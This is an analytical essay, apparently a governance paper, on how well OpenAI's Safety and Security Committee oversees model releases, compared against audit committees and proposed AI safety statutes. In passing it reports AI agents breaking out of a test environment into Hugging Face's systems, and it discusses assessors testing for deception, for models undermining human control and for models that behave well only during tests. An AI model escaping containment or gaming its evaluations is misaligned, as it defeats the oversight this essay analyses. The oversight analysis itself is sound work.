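The complaint came up again in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had resigned, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She said the board's concerns included lies and resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, but she did not believe him.

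According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman disputed sworn testimony by McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, that he had misled them. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman misled the directors. Either way, a board that doubts its chief executive's honesty needs other sources of information.

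### From advice to a power to halt releases

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024. Its four directors were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five members were technical leaders at OpenAI, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Altman and these five worked for the company, so employees made up six of the nine original members. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

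Stock exchange rules would not allow an audit committee like this, because executives would be overseeing their own work. The arrangement made some sense, since the head of a safety team knows the models far better than most outside directors. But the committee could hardly give the board a view independent of management's while the chief executive and five of his subordinates outnumbered the outsiders.

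Altman left the committee later in 2024. On 15 September that year, the nonprofit's board signed a written consent setting out the committee's authority. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By November 2025 the committee had four members, all directors, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

The committee gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured to raise money more easily. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect the public's interest in charities, could have objected to the plan, and they used that power to negotiate with OpenAI.

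OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October. It includes these terms:

- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
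- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair receives everything that board regularly gets, and anything else it gets about AI safety.
- The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

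The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments and calls the SSC "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

The halting power is stronger than any power an audit committee has over the accounts, on which it only makes recommendations. The approval right is harder to assess because the memorandum defines it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had.

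The main change may therefore be that the SSC's powers are harder to take away. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, although it doesn't need the attorney general's permission.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer under oath at trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that want stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the transcript in a critical report. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In many other cases, he said, members' requests for information or more data before the final review had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

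Kolter's account is the best evidence that the SSC's oversight is substantive. Two of the five tests for telling substance from ceremony are whether members' questions change anything and whether the committee ever refuses or delays. By his account, the SSC passes both. A delay costs OpenAI money and may let a competitor release first, so a committee working only for show would have good reason to avoid one. The requests for data are further evidence, because members evidently did not accept the first answer they got.

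Kolter had an interest in making his committee look active, but he testified about specific events that could be checked against OpenAI's files. That makes his account more reliable than committee members' survey answers. The advocacy groups also accepted his account and marked OpenAI as compliant with the halting clause.

The testimony leaves out how long the delays were, which models they affected and what OpenAI changed as a result. A two-day wait for a missing test result is very different from a month spent retraining a model. The significance of the delays also depends on how many models the committee reviewed in the roughly 20 months Kolter was describing. If it reviewed ten, it formally delayed one in five, but if it reviewed forty, it delayed one in twenty.

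The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's authority, or that members asked only for delays they expected management to accept. Canadian audit committee members similarly took the absence of disputes as a sign of their power, though it was open to the same two explanations. A delay that OpenAI's executives had opposed but still carried out would be stronger evidence of the committee's authority.

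OpenAI has also held back a model with no sign that the SSC required it to. In September 2026, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have prompted this decision, but managers can also stop a release themselves. The decision is weak evidence about the SSC until OpenAI explains who made it.

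### What reaches the committee

Two other tests ask who sets the agenda and what information members get other than through management. OpenAI has published very little about either.

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. Under this policy, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC then oversees the decision.

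By this point, two groups of insiders may have resolved their disagreement, much as a CFO and an audit partner agree on a figure before the audit committee sees it. Suppose the advisory group wanted six weeks of extra testing and leadership agreed to two. If the committee's papers include only the two-week figure, members have no reason to ask about the other four weeks. They could evaluate the decision much better if they saw the original recommendation and any dissent. OpenAI may well provide these, but it has not said so publicly.

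The chair's right to attend the PBC's board meetings is valuable because Kolter can hear how directors discuss safety alongside revenue and competitors. But the memorandum gives this right only to the chair, so the other committee members depend partly on what he tells them. Kolter also may not learn about a problem at these meetings if managers don't tell the board about it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026). According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. In late June, the people responding to one of these signs advised that stopping the test "was not required".

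In early September the advocacy groups could not find out whether anyone had told the SSC about these signs. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the investigation into the incident. That is a proper job for the committee, but OpenAI's statement leaves open what members knew beforehand.

If nobody told the committee about the signs, it was in much the same position as WorldCom's audit committee. If members heard about them and accepted the staff's advice, they were closer to Enron's. They might also have asked for changes that turned out to be too weak. The public record is consistent with all three.

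Some allowance for hindsight is fair here too. The staff who first noticed the agents' odd behaviour did not grasp its significance, and a committee that heard about every oddity in every test would soon stop reading the reports. But an outside committee could usefully question the decision to continue a test after a warning.

The incident also exposes a possible gap in the committee's oversight. The SSC's best-known power is to halt a release, and Kolter's examples concerned releases, but the agents escaped during testing. The committee's formal authority covers "model development and deployment", so it can review tests too, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security action. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the SSC must approve risky internal tests or only hears about them when a model is nearly ready for release.

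### Part-time members without known staff

The remaining test is whether members have enough time for the work. SSC members serve part-time, and Kolter also runs a university department. OpenAI does not publish how often the committee meets, how long its meetings last or how far in advance members receive their papers.

Audit committees are part-time too, but they have an external auditor and usually an internal audit department to do the checking. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired several people for its grantmaking. When a lawyer asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that it did not. He said the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

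The advocacy groups took this as a worrying sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role. That may be too harsh, because Taylor was answering a question about research, and an audit committee doesn't prepare accounts either. Still, the SSC needs someone to check the company's work. If it has no staff or outside adviser, it has to rely on tests that the company designed, ran and described.

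If the SSC is short of staff, the nonprofit's board could ask for a small team to work for it, because the board has the final say on what help it reasonably needs. The board might hesitate because most of its directors also sit on the board of the PBC, which would have to provide the team. It might also hesitate because employees on loan would return to the PBC afterwards, which would make them cautious about embarrassing their managers. WorldCom's internal auditors had a similar problem with the CFO.

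The SSC has much more expertise in what it oversees than boards that oversee cybersecurity without a specialist. Kolter specializes in machine learning. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at the trial that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026.

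In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said this publicly on his first day as a director, so he is unlikely to be satisfied with superficial reassurance.

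Christiano was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took these issues, but he was careful not to endorse OpenAI's practices. He wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment is a good reason to expect the committee to ask harder questions, although Enron's audit committee also had expertise and still failed.

### Nine directors on both boards

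Christiano's appointment also met a deadline, with several weeks to spare. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like the SSC's chair, serves only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, called this the bare minimum. By its count, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not on the PBC's board.

Every audit committee member also sits on the board of the company whose accounts the committee oversees, and people don't usually see this as a conflict. Overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC is different because the nonprofit's board is supposed to put the mission first. A director may approve an ambitious sales target for the PBC and then, as a director of the nonprofit, consider a delay that would make the PBC miss it.

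The mission-only rule is meant to deal with this conflict by requiring directors on either board to ignore the effect on shareholders when they decide safety and security matters. Directors can no longer reject a delay on the grounds that it would be bad for investors, but they still know the target they have just approved, and outsiders can't observe which considerations influenced them.

Before Christiano joined, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the PBC's board, so the other three members of the committee O'Brien described must have been on both boards. If none of them has left, the SSC now has two members who sit only on the nonprofit's board and three who sit on both.

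Not For Private Gain also criticised the appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, because each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Buying the company's product differs from taking the consulting fees that Section 301 forbids. Customers may want safer models, but they may also want them quickly, and it is reasonable to ask how such directors handle a conflict.

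Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. An officer of the supervised company therefore helps teach its supervisors their duties, much like the security officers who taught their own boards about cybersecurity. The outside lawyers' involvement makes this less of a concern.

### A letter from three dismissed employees

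WorldCom's audit committee acted quickly once an employee brought evidence directly to its chair, so it matters whether OpenAI's staff feel able to approach the SSC.

In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the SSC and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside safety organisations. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

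Outsiders can't settle who was right, because the facts are in confidential emails and personnel files. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it's safest to say nothing, and the committee would then hear fewer concerns.

The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor. A public reply from the SSC would show that employees can get its attention, although personnel matters limit what it could say.

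In the letter, Mikita Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members as well as senior executives. This is encouraging about the SSC's possible sources, because it means at least some directors had contact with staff below senior management, which WorldCom's audit committee hardly had. He did not say whether these directors were on the SSC.

The California memorandum does not give the SSC a complaints channel like the one Section 301 requires. OpenAI may have one under its own policies, but a channel that leads to management would not help the committee much. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on new models until independent oversight exists. The request suggests that they did not consider the SSC sufficient.

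### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident alarmed the AI field, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four evaluators. All four study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

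The assessors could become the SSC's equivalent of an external auditor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in some detail:

| | External auditor of a listed US company | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The audit committee | OpenAI signed the agreement |
| Who pays | The company, with the committee overseeing the fee | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
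| Where disagreements go | The audit committee | OpenAI executives and the SSC, or the SSC directly |
| Who receives the full findings | The audit committee | The SSC |

Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw written reasoning. It may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

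The SSC will receive Transluce's complete findings, including confidential information and results about internal-only models. Transluce can't publish the results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its public report. This is the clearest example so far of information reaching the committee without management editing it first. The results about internal models are especially useful because the Hugging Face incident happened during a test rather than after a release.

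OpenAI still has a good deal of control over what the assessors find. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to the same article, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

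That rule would probably make employees more reluctant to share bad news. Heads of internal audit already find it hard to criticise executives in a private session, and here the company would know about the conversation in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

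The other assessors have somewhat different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers will at least know what it could not examine. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

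Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a consultant than an auditor, as Mowshowitz (2026) also argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved credit for a voluntary programme, but that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

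OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But the SSC would lose much of the benefit of having assessors if it received their findings only after management had prepared a reply, as could happen at Runic.

Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027, so the arrangement has not yet been tested. One sign that it works would be the SSC deciding a disagreement about access in an assessor's favour. Someone on the committee will also have to read long technical reports closely, which again raises the question of staff.

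### Ceremonial, or only undisclosed?

Not For Private Gain's September report assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. The group rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", usually because it had seen no sign of a breach. Two were not yet due, one was uncertain and one was partially met. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's directors.

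The groups have opposed OpenAI for some time and had good reason to point out any clear violation of the SSC's powers, but they did not find one. They question the committee's resources because there is no public evidence that it has staff, and they question the mission-only rule because of incidents that might also have happened at a well-meaning company. Their report makes a strong case for more disclosure but a much weaker case that the committee is a sham.

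Outsiders know of only a few features that were or are largely ceremonial. The clearest is the original committee of May 2024, because it could only advise and insiders held most of its seats. The second nonprofit-only director satisfies the memorandum but leaves the two boards almost identical, although Christiano may still make a difference on the SSC. As of September 2026, OpenAI had also not updated its Preparedness Framework to mention the SSC's power to halt a release. This is decoupling in an unusual direction, since Kolter's testimony suggests the committee had more influence in practice than the policy described.

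OpenAI has not published the written consent of September 2024 or the contract behind the approval right. It also has not said who sets the SSC's agenda, how often the committee meets, whether it has staff or what it knew before July 2026. This lack of disclosure does not show whether the committee is diligent or idle.

California's attorney general knows more than the public because OpenAI must give that office the contract. The memorandum also provides for regular meetings between the office and two groups, the PBC's senior managers and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee. It mentions no meetings with the SSC, so the attorney general may learn about safety oversight mainly from people who do not carry it out.

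OpenAI has good reasons to keep some things secret. A full account of why the committee delayed a model could reveal how to misuse it, so silence about a particular model's weaknesses should not count against the committee. But this reason doesn't apply to the number of meetings, staff members or delays. Kolter disclosed the number of formal delays in open court, with no obvious sign of harm. Silence about such basic figures should therefore count somewhat against the committee.

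OpenAI's first annual report is an obvious place to publish them. The memorandum requires the PBC to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when the advocacy groups wrote in early September. The memorandum does not require the report to cover the SSC, and any assessment of the SSC's oversight in it would come from the company the SSC oversees.

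## Remedies tried on audit committees, and their use in an AI safety statute

Audit committees get most of their information from management, often late and after others have agreed on what to tell them. Companies and regulators have tried several remedies, which the drafters of a law on AI safety committees could borrow. Few researchers have tested the remedies separately, so much of the evidence comes from surveys and individual cases.

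### Private sessions and a direct line for internal audit

Private sessions address people's reluctance to criticise an executive who is in the room. At the drug company GSK, the audit committee meets the auditor privately at the end of its meetings, and the chair sees the audit partner separately. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors and sets the country's corporate governance code, reproduces GSK's description in its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025).

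Evidence that private sessions with the auditor change behaviour is mostly anecdotal and mixed. Bob Cunningham, a British committee chair, thought they deterred fraud, but at Enron they mostly produced expressions of comfort. A session becomes a formality when the CFO stays in the room, as at Harrier, or when members ask only whether the auditor is happy. "Which of your corrections did management refuse?" is a better question because a false answer is easier to expose later.

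A direct reporting line for internal audit targets the problem at WorldCom, where the CFO could steer the internal auditors away from the accounts. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. However, these studies mostly concern internal audit in general rather than the reporting line, and the link may exist because well-run companies spend more on internal audit.

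Surveys that Brennan and Kirwan summarise found better internal audit where the audit committee had informal contact with the internal auditors. Regular contact may therefore matter more than formal reporting lines, although good internal auditors may also be easier to talk to.

The reporting line means little if the CFO still sets the internal auditors' pay and budget. The committee's check on internal audit can become a formality too. In the FRC's 2025 sample, 65 companies said their audit committee had reviewed internal audit's effectiveness, but only 42 gave any detail. Some used feedback from managers, who may give low marks to the auditors who cause them the most trouble. One company reported an outside review.

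### Advisers and complaints

An adviser with a separate budget helps a committee that can't tell whether the CFO's argument is right. At WorldCom, the CFO might have persuaded the committee's non-accountants if KPMG had not contradicted him, although KPMG was the company's new auditor rather than a hired adviser. But members also have to want advice, and nobody on Enron's committee asked for a second opinion.

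Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on suitable experts, so a committee may hire an adviser mainly to have an opinion on file. Brennan and Kirwan note that some court findings have questioned how far directors can rely on experts, which gives committee members a reason to test the advice. The adviser is more useful if the committee also chooses the firm and writes the question it answers.

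Confidential complaints channels are for warnings that managers would otherwise stop or soften. Brennan and Kirwan say researchers know little about how audit committees handle whistleblowing, so the case for these channels rests largely on episodes such as WorldCom, where warnings reached the committee's chair directly, and Enron, where they did not.

A complaint channel can exist for years without changing anything. A committee learns almost nothing from a quarterly report that "14 complaints were received and 14 closed", and a quarter without complaints could mean that all is well or that employees are afraid to complain. Members therefore need to read the serious complaints themselves.

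### Agendas and public reports

A chair who sets the agenda can raise matters that management would rather avoid. The evidence comes mainly from committee chairs describing their own methods, along with the Malaysian interviews, which describe committees using the agenda to manage disputes. The remedy becomes a formality when the chair signs an agenda that management drafted. A chair can add only subjects they have heard about, so this remedy depends on the other remedies.

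Public reports are meant to let shareholders see whether the committee did any real work. A 2012 change to Britain's governance code called on audit committees to describe the significant issues they had considered in the accounts and how they had dealt with them. The FRC then worked with 19 companies and 26 investors on *Reporting of Audit Committees* (2013), which advised committees to "say what you did (not just what you do)". Investors wanted to know what members had debated, what evidence they had used and which ranges of figures they had considered.

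Britain also requires the auditor to say publicly if the committee's report does not properly address matters the auditor raised with it. This is a stronger safeguard than advice on wording, because the auditor knows what it told the committee. It does not help when the auditor and the CFO settle a dispute without telling the committee.

Brennan and Kirwan point out that the examples in the 2013 document favoured words such as "examined" over "reviewed". A committee can easily follow this advice on wording without reading its papers any more closely.

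Later evidence from Britain is disappointing. YouGov interviewed 50 chairs for the FRC's *Audit committee chairs' views on and approach to audit quality*. In *New research with Audit Committee Chairs published* (2022), the FRC said that, as in the previous year, there were few signs that chairs regularly challenged senior managers. Some chairs also struggled to tell a good audit from good service.

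By 2025, 63% of the FTSE 100 companies and 51% of the FTSE 250 companies in the FRC's sample referred to its new minimum standard for audit committees. Most of these companies said only that they complied. The standard had not yet taken effect under the code, so fuller reports may follow.

A detailed and honest public report can still describe an audit committee endorsing management's opinion. The FRC praised a report from Hollywood Bowl, which runs bowling alleys, that explains in detail how the committee judged the auditor. The assessment began with a paper containing management's conclusion that the audit had been effective. The committee also drew on its own observations, and it agreed with management.

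This evidence suggests that a statute should require committees to report facts that are hard to embellish, such as the number of approvals they postponed. It does not prove that public reporting failed, since nobody knows what the audit committees would have done without it.

### Members who feel more responsible

Kang, Trotman and Trotman (2015), in *The effect of an Audit Judgment Rule*, give some reason to doubt that a law telling committee members to be more sceptical would be enough. They studied how members would question an auditor about an accounting estimate under a proposed legal rule. The rule would stop courts and inspectors from second-guessing an auditor's reasoned judgement if the auditor had reached it rigorously and in good faith.

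Members felt more accountable for the accounts under this rule, but on average they asked neither more questions nor more probing ones. When the auditor also moved towards more innovative methods, members felt more comfortable with the estimate. The results differed with members' backgrounds, so some members may have become more sceptical despite the average result.

The rule was about auditors, so the study only indirectly tests a duty placed on committee members. But the result fits the experiment on audit adjustments, in which members felt more responsible but only the accountants gave the auditor more support. Changing what members receive, and when, looks more promising than telling them to try harder.

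### Internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed applying one of these remedies to companies that build the most advanced models. Each company would set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The head of risk would tell directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment.

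The team would check a developer's safety tests for several weaknesses. The company may not have tested for a dangerous ability at all, or laboratory results may predict real-world behaviour poorly. The people who built the model may also have run the tests, and they have a reason to play down bad results. Most tests record what a model does but not why, so a model that behaves well only during tests could pass.

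Schuett also wanted internal auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its own safety policy. These policies can require a costly pause, which gives employees a motive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Employees could take concerns to the audit team, which could report them to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

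Schuett acknowledged that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Internal audits would also slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thought internal auditors might have added weeks or months to that by finding flaws in the risk assessment. He argued that such a delay could benefit the developer as well as society. When he wrote, no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit team.

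In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of audit: of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls), and of governance (including safety committees and the procedure for approving releases). Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Governance audits cost less, and they stay valid longer because committees and procedures change less often than models.

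Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an employed head of internal audit with outside specialists, which would let the company give people different levels of access to its secrets. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit would cover about three releases, and its findings could be several models out of date by the next audit. A safety committee could use yearly audits to check its own procedures, but it would need fresh evidence on each model.

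### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main law on advanced AI. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those practices are and is not required to have a board committee.

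If a covered company does write a committee into its framework, however, SB 53 requires it to follow that framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest covered company. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 requires an anonymous complaints process for employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. The company must give the person who complained a monthly update and share complaints with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a complaint with an officer or director accused in it.

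The quarterly minimum is slow for this industry. A complaint made just after one quarterly report could wait about 90 days for the next, which is most of the 110 days between major releases. The directors might not read a warning about a model until after the company has released it.

New York's law is similar on governance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its transparency requirements use the same phrase, "internal governance practices", and do not call for a board committee. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act also lets a new state office make rules, which might add detail on governance.

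The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have agreed to follow, comes closer. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must assign responsibility for checking how well it manages its most serious risks, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The code lets the company choose who does the checking.

### What a statute would have to specify

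A law that required only that each developer have a safety committee would leave the most important choices to management. The evidence on audit committees suggests what else the law should specify.

Committee members, the head of internal audit and the outside assessor should each be able to put items on the agenda. Management should be able to comment on an item but not remove it. At Runic, the finance director could leave important points out of every paper except the auditors' memorandum.

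The heads of internal audit and safety testing should report directly to the committee and meet it regularly without other executives. The company should need the committee's consent to dismiss either of them or cut their pay, since one head of internal audit lost their job before they could tell the committee about a problem. Serious complaints should reach the committee's chair within days.

The committee should receive its papers a fixed number of days before a vote. Five days would be similar to what many audit committees ask for and would leave some time for further tests. The papers should include both the safety staff's first written recommendation and the version that executives approved. The deadline should also apply before the company starts using a powerful model widely in-house, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

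The committee should choose an outside assessor to fill the external auditor's role, and the assessor should send its findings to the committee and management at the same time. The law should forbid the committee from delegating this choice to management, which the audit committee in Fiolleau and colleagues' study did. SB 53 only requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so a company could comply by reporting that none were.

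The committee should record every refusal, every delay, and every condition it attaches to an approval. It could publish yearly totals and send the details to a regulator in confidence. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and dangerous information from published documents if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. The same approach would work for the committee's record.

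### A release decision in eight days

An invented example shows the difference these rules could make. In tests, a developer's new model gives useful help with a cyberattack in 3% of attempts, but company policy allows no more than 1%. Engineers install a filter. The head of safety testing asks for 300 new attempts, which would take six days at 50 a day. A competitor is about to launch a model, so executives approve only 50 attempts, on day 1, and plan to release their own model on day 8. None of the 50 attempts gets any help.

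This result is weaker than it looks. Suppose that the filter did nothing and each attempt still has a 3% chance of getting help. The chance that 50 attempts in a row would get none is:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

For 300 attempts, the chance would be about 0.01%. The larger test could also show whether the model meets the company's limit, since a model that helped in exactly 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of never helping in 300.

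| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| When papers arrive | Evening of day 7 | Day 3 |
| What the papers contain | A statement that the new tests found no problems | The result of the 50 attempts and the original request for 300 |
| Who briefs the committee | Executives, with the head of safety testing beside them | Executives, then the head of safety testing and the outside assessor in private |
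| When the other 250 attempts could end | Day 12, if a member asks on day 8 | Day 8, if a member asks on day 4 |
| Earliest release after those tests | Day 13 | Day 9 |

Without the rules, a member would probably ask whether the safety team was comfortable, hear that it was, and vote to approve. Even a member who suspected that 50 attempts were too few would have to delay the release by five days to get another 250. With the rules, the same request would delay it by only one day, because the tests can run while members are reading. If the filter did nothing, the extra attempts should find seven or eight problems.

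The committee could still see the request for 300 attempts and approve the release without them, but the record would show that its members did so knowingly. The members may also need the assessor to explain why 50 attempts are too few, since a clean result sounds reassuring to people who rarely work with probabilities.

The law would need an exception for emergencies, such as an update that fixes a dangerous flaw in a model people are already using. Executives could abuse the exception by calling a competitor's launch an emergency. A reasonable compromise would let the committee vote to waive the five days if it records its reasons.

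### Whether more rules mean more ceremony

Critics can fairly object that new procedures give a company more ways to look careful. Meyer and Rowan would expect a developer to adopt the structures the law requires and carry on much as before. The formalistic accounting decisions that directors described to Cohen and colleagues fit that expectation.

An experiment on auditors supports part of this objection. Kang, Piercey and Trotman tested the rule that would protect auditors' reasoned judgements in *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* The rule made auditors less likely to choose innovative procedures, especially when the risk was high, even though they thought those procedures worked better. Safety staff under a similar law might choose familiar tests that are easy to defend over new ones that would find more problems.

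This is a good argument against rules that describe careful behaviour in general terms, but a weaker one against rules that change what members know or how hard it is for them to ask questions. A company can comply with a duty to "consider safety thoroughly" by adding a paragraph to the minutes, but to comply with the five-day rule it has to send the papers while there is still time to run more tests. The law should also leave the choice of tests open, so that staff can try a better one without being punished.

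Rules of this kind can still fail. If the committee always sees the first written recommendation, executives may ask the head of safety testing to agree on a number by telephone before writing anything down. The request for 300 attempts would then never appear in the papers. The head of safety testing could still mention the request in a private meeting with the committee, but would have to be willing to contradict the executives they work with every day.
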